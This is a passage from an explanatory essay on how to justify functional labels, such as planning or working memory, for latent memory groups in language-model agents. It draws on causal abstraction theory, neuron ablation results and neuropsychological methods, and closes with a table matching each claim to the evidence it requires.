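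Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under fairly weak assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the map can be arbitrarily complex. They also tested language models with random weights, which can't do the task. With a sufficiently flexible map, swaps in these models agreed with the chosen algorithm 100% of the time, so a perfect match can come from the map rather than the model.

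A common safeguard is to allow only linear maps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), which defends the approach, reports that no pretrained large language model is known to represent a causal variable non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some concepts are encoded non-linearly, so the restriction could miss real structure.

Researchers can remove or swap a whole latent memory without an alignment map. But if they name its functional role after seeing the results, as happened with MemGen's clusters, they have freedom similar to that of choosing a map.

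### When a functional name is justified

A functional name is useful if it correctly predicts new results. Hu and colleagues, who discuss the finch example, recommend stating the operation that a component supposedly performs, then predicting where and when its loss should matter and what should stay the same. If a cluster stores plans, removing it should do more harm on tasks with more steps. The harm should shrink when the agent receives a written plan, and the format of its tool calls should not change. These predictions would not follow if the cluster only reminded the agent to use its search tool.

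The functional label should also hold across tasks. The best cross-task evidence comes from ablations by Han and colleagues, which targeted neurons in language models rather than agent memory.

| Domain of the ablated neurons | Average accuracy drop on other tasks in the domain (%) | Average drop in other domains (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
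| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Performance in each domain also fell far more when models lost that domain's neurons than when they lost those of other domains. The errors also matched the type of neurons removed. Models without the language neurons made grammatical mistakes but could largely still reason, while models without the physical reasoning neurons reached wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

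Tasks in one domain share vocabulary, but that alone probably doesn't explain why the tasks divide more finely than language versus everything else. When Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which represents the meanings of the words but can't solve the reasoning tasks, they found only that coarse division. Still, "physical reasoning" describes the tasks that need these neurons, not the operation the neurons perform.

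*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) found less clear divisions between functions, using categories borrowed from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. Targeted damage to the models could isolate particular language functions, but the resulting patterns of impairment overlapped heavily.

Another test is to start with an agent that has no latent memory and restore only one group. This is more informative than undoing a removal, which just recreates the original agent. If the group is planning memory, planning errors should fall while tool errors stay about the same. Restoring a random group of the same size would show how much any memory helps.

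A more demanding version replaces the group with an artificial substitute. Jonas and Kording mention, as one standard of understanding, describing a part so accurately that a synthetic component could replace it. For planning memory, researchers could build a vector that represents a plan they wrote themselves, with an unusual but valid order of steps. If the agent followed that order, that would be strong evidence that this part of its memory can direct its plans. Giving the agent the same plan as text would be easier but less informative, because the text might help it without acting through this part of its memory.

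### Comparing agent memory with human memory

MemGen makes a further claim when it calls its memory faculties "human-like". Salehjahromi and colleagues argue that researchers should compare the questions they ask about brains and language models, not the anatomy. In their view, a component shouldn't be called an "artificial hippocampus" merely because it takes part in retrieval.

The same caution applies to "working memory". Human working memory can hold only a few items at once, and distractions disrupt it. To show that a cluster resembles it, researchers could give the agent more items to track, or add distractions, and check whether the cluster's contribution changes in a similar way. Finding more misunderstandings after removing the cluster would not be enough. Language models also lack what Salehjahromi and colleagues call lived episodic memory, the memory of personally experienced events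 with their sensory and emotional context.

The experimental methods transfer better than the names. According to Davies, neuropsychologists usually assume that damage removes parts of the system without adding new ones or massively reorganising the rest. They also usually assume that all healthy people have the same basic mental architecture, so that patients can be compared. Researchers can test both assumptions in agents by recording how the remaining parts respond to a removal, and by training the same memory module from several random starts to see whether the same division of labour appears. They can also remove group A from an agent, restore it, and then remove group B, which is like giving one patient two different injuries with a full recovery in between.

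Salehjahromi and colleagues propose judging memory interventions in brains and models by the same criteria. These include whether an intervention affects only the intended memory, whether it works with related cues, and whether its effect lasts or can be reversed. They add that a result in a language model can suggest a hypothesis about the brain but isn't evidence for it.

### What each claim requires

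The following claims about a group of latent memories run roughly from the weakest to the strongest.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Removing the group changes the agent's behaviour | More outcomes change than between two intact runs |
| Losing this particular group causes the change | The effect is larger than for matched random removals and holds for several replacement values |
| The information in the group matters | Swaps move the agent's behaviour toward the donor run in a predictable way |
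| The group matters more for planning than for tool use | Separate tests of both abilities, with a difference that task difficulty and the choice of measure can't explain |
| Different groups support different abilities | A crossed double dissociation, with little overlap between the removed memories, that recurs on new data |
| The group supports planning in general | Predicted losses on varied planning tasks that share no other special requirement |
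| The group performs a specific planning function, such as storing the next step | Tests on which rival explanations disagree, and the predicted behaviour when researchers return the group alone or insert a substitute |

A group can meet the last standard but fail the first if another group stores the same information. Researchers therefore need to remove a group together with its likely backups before concluding that it has no role in planning.
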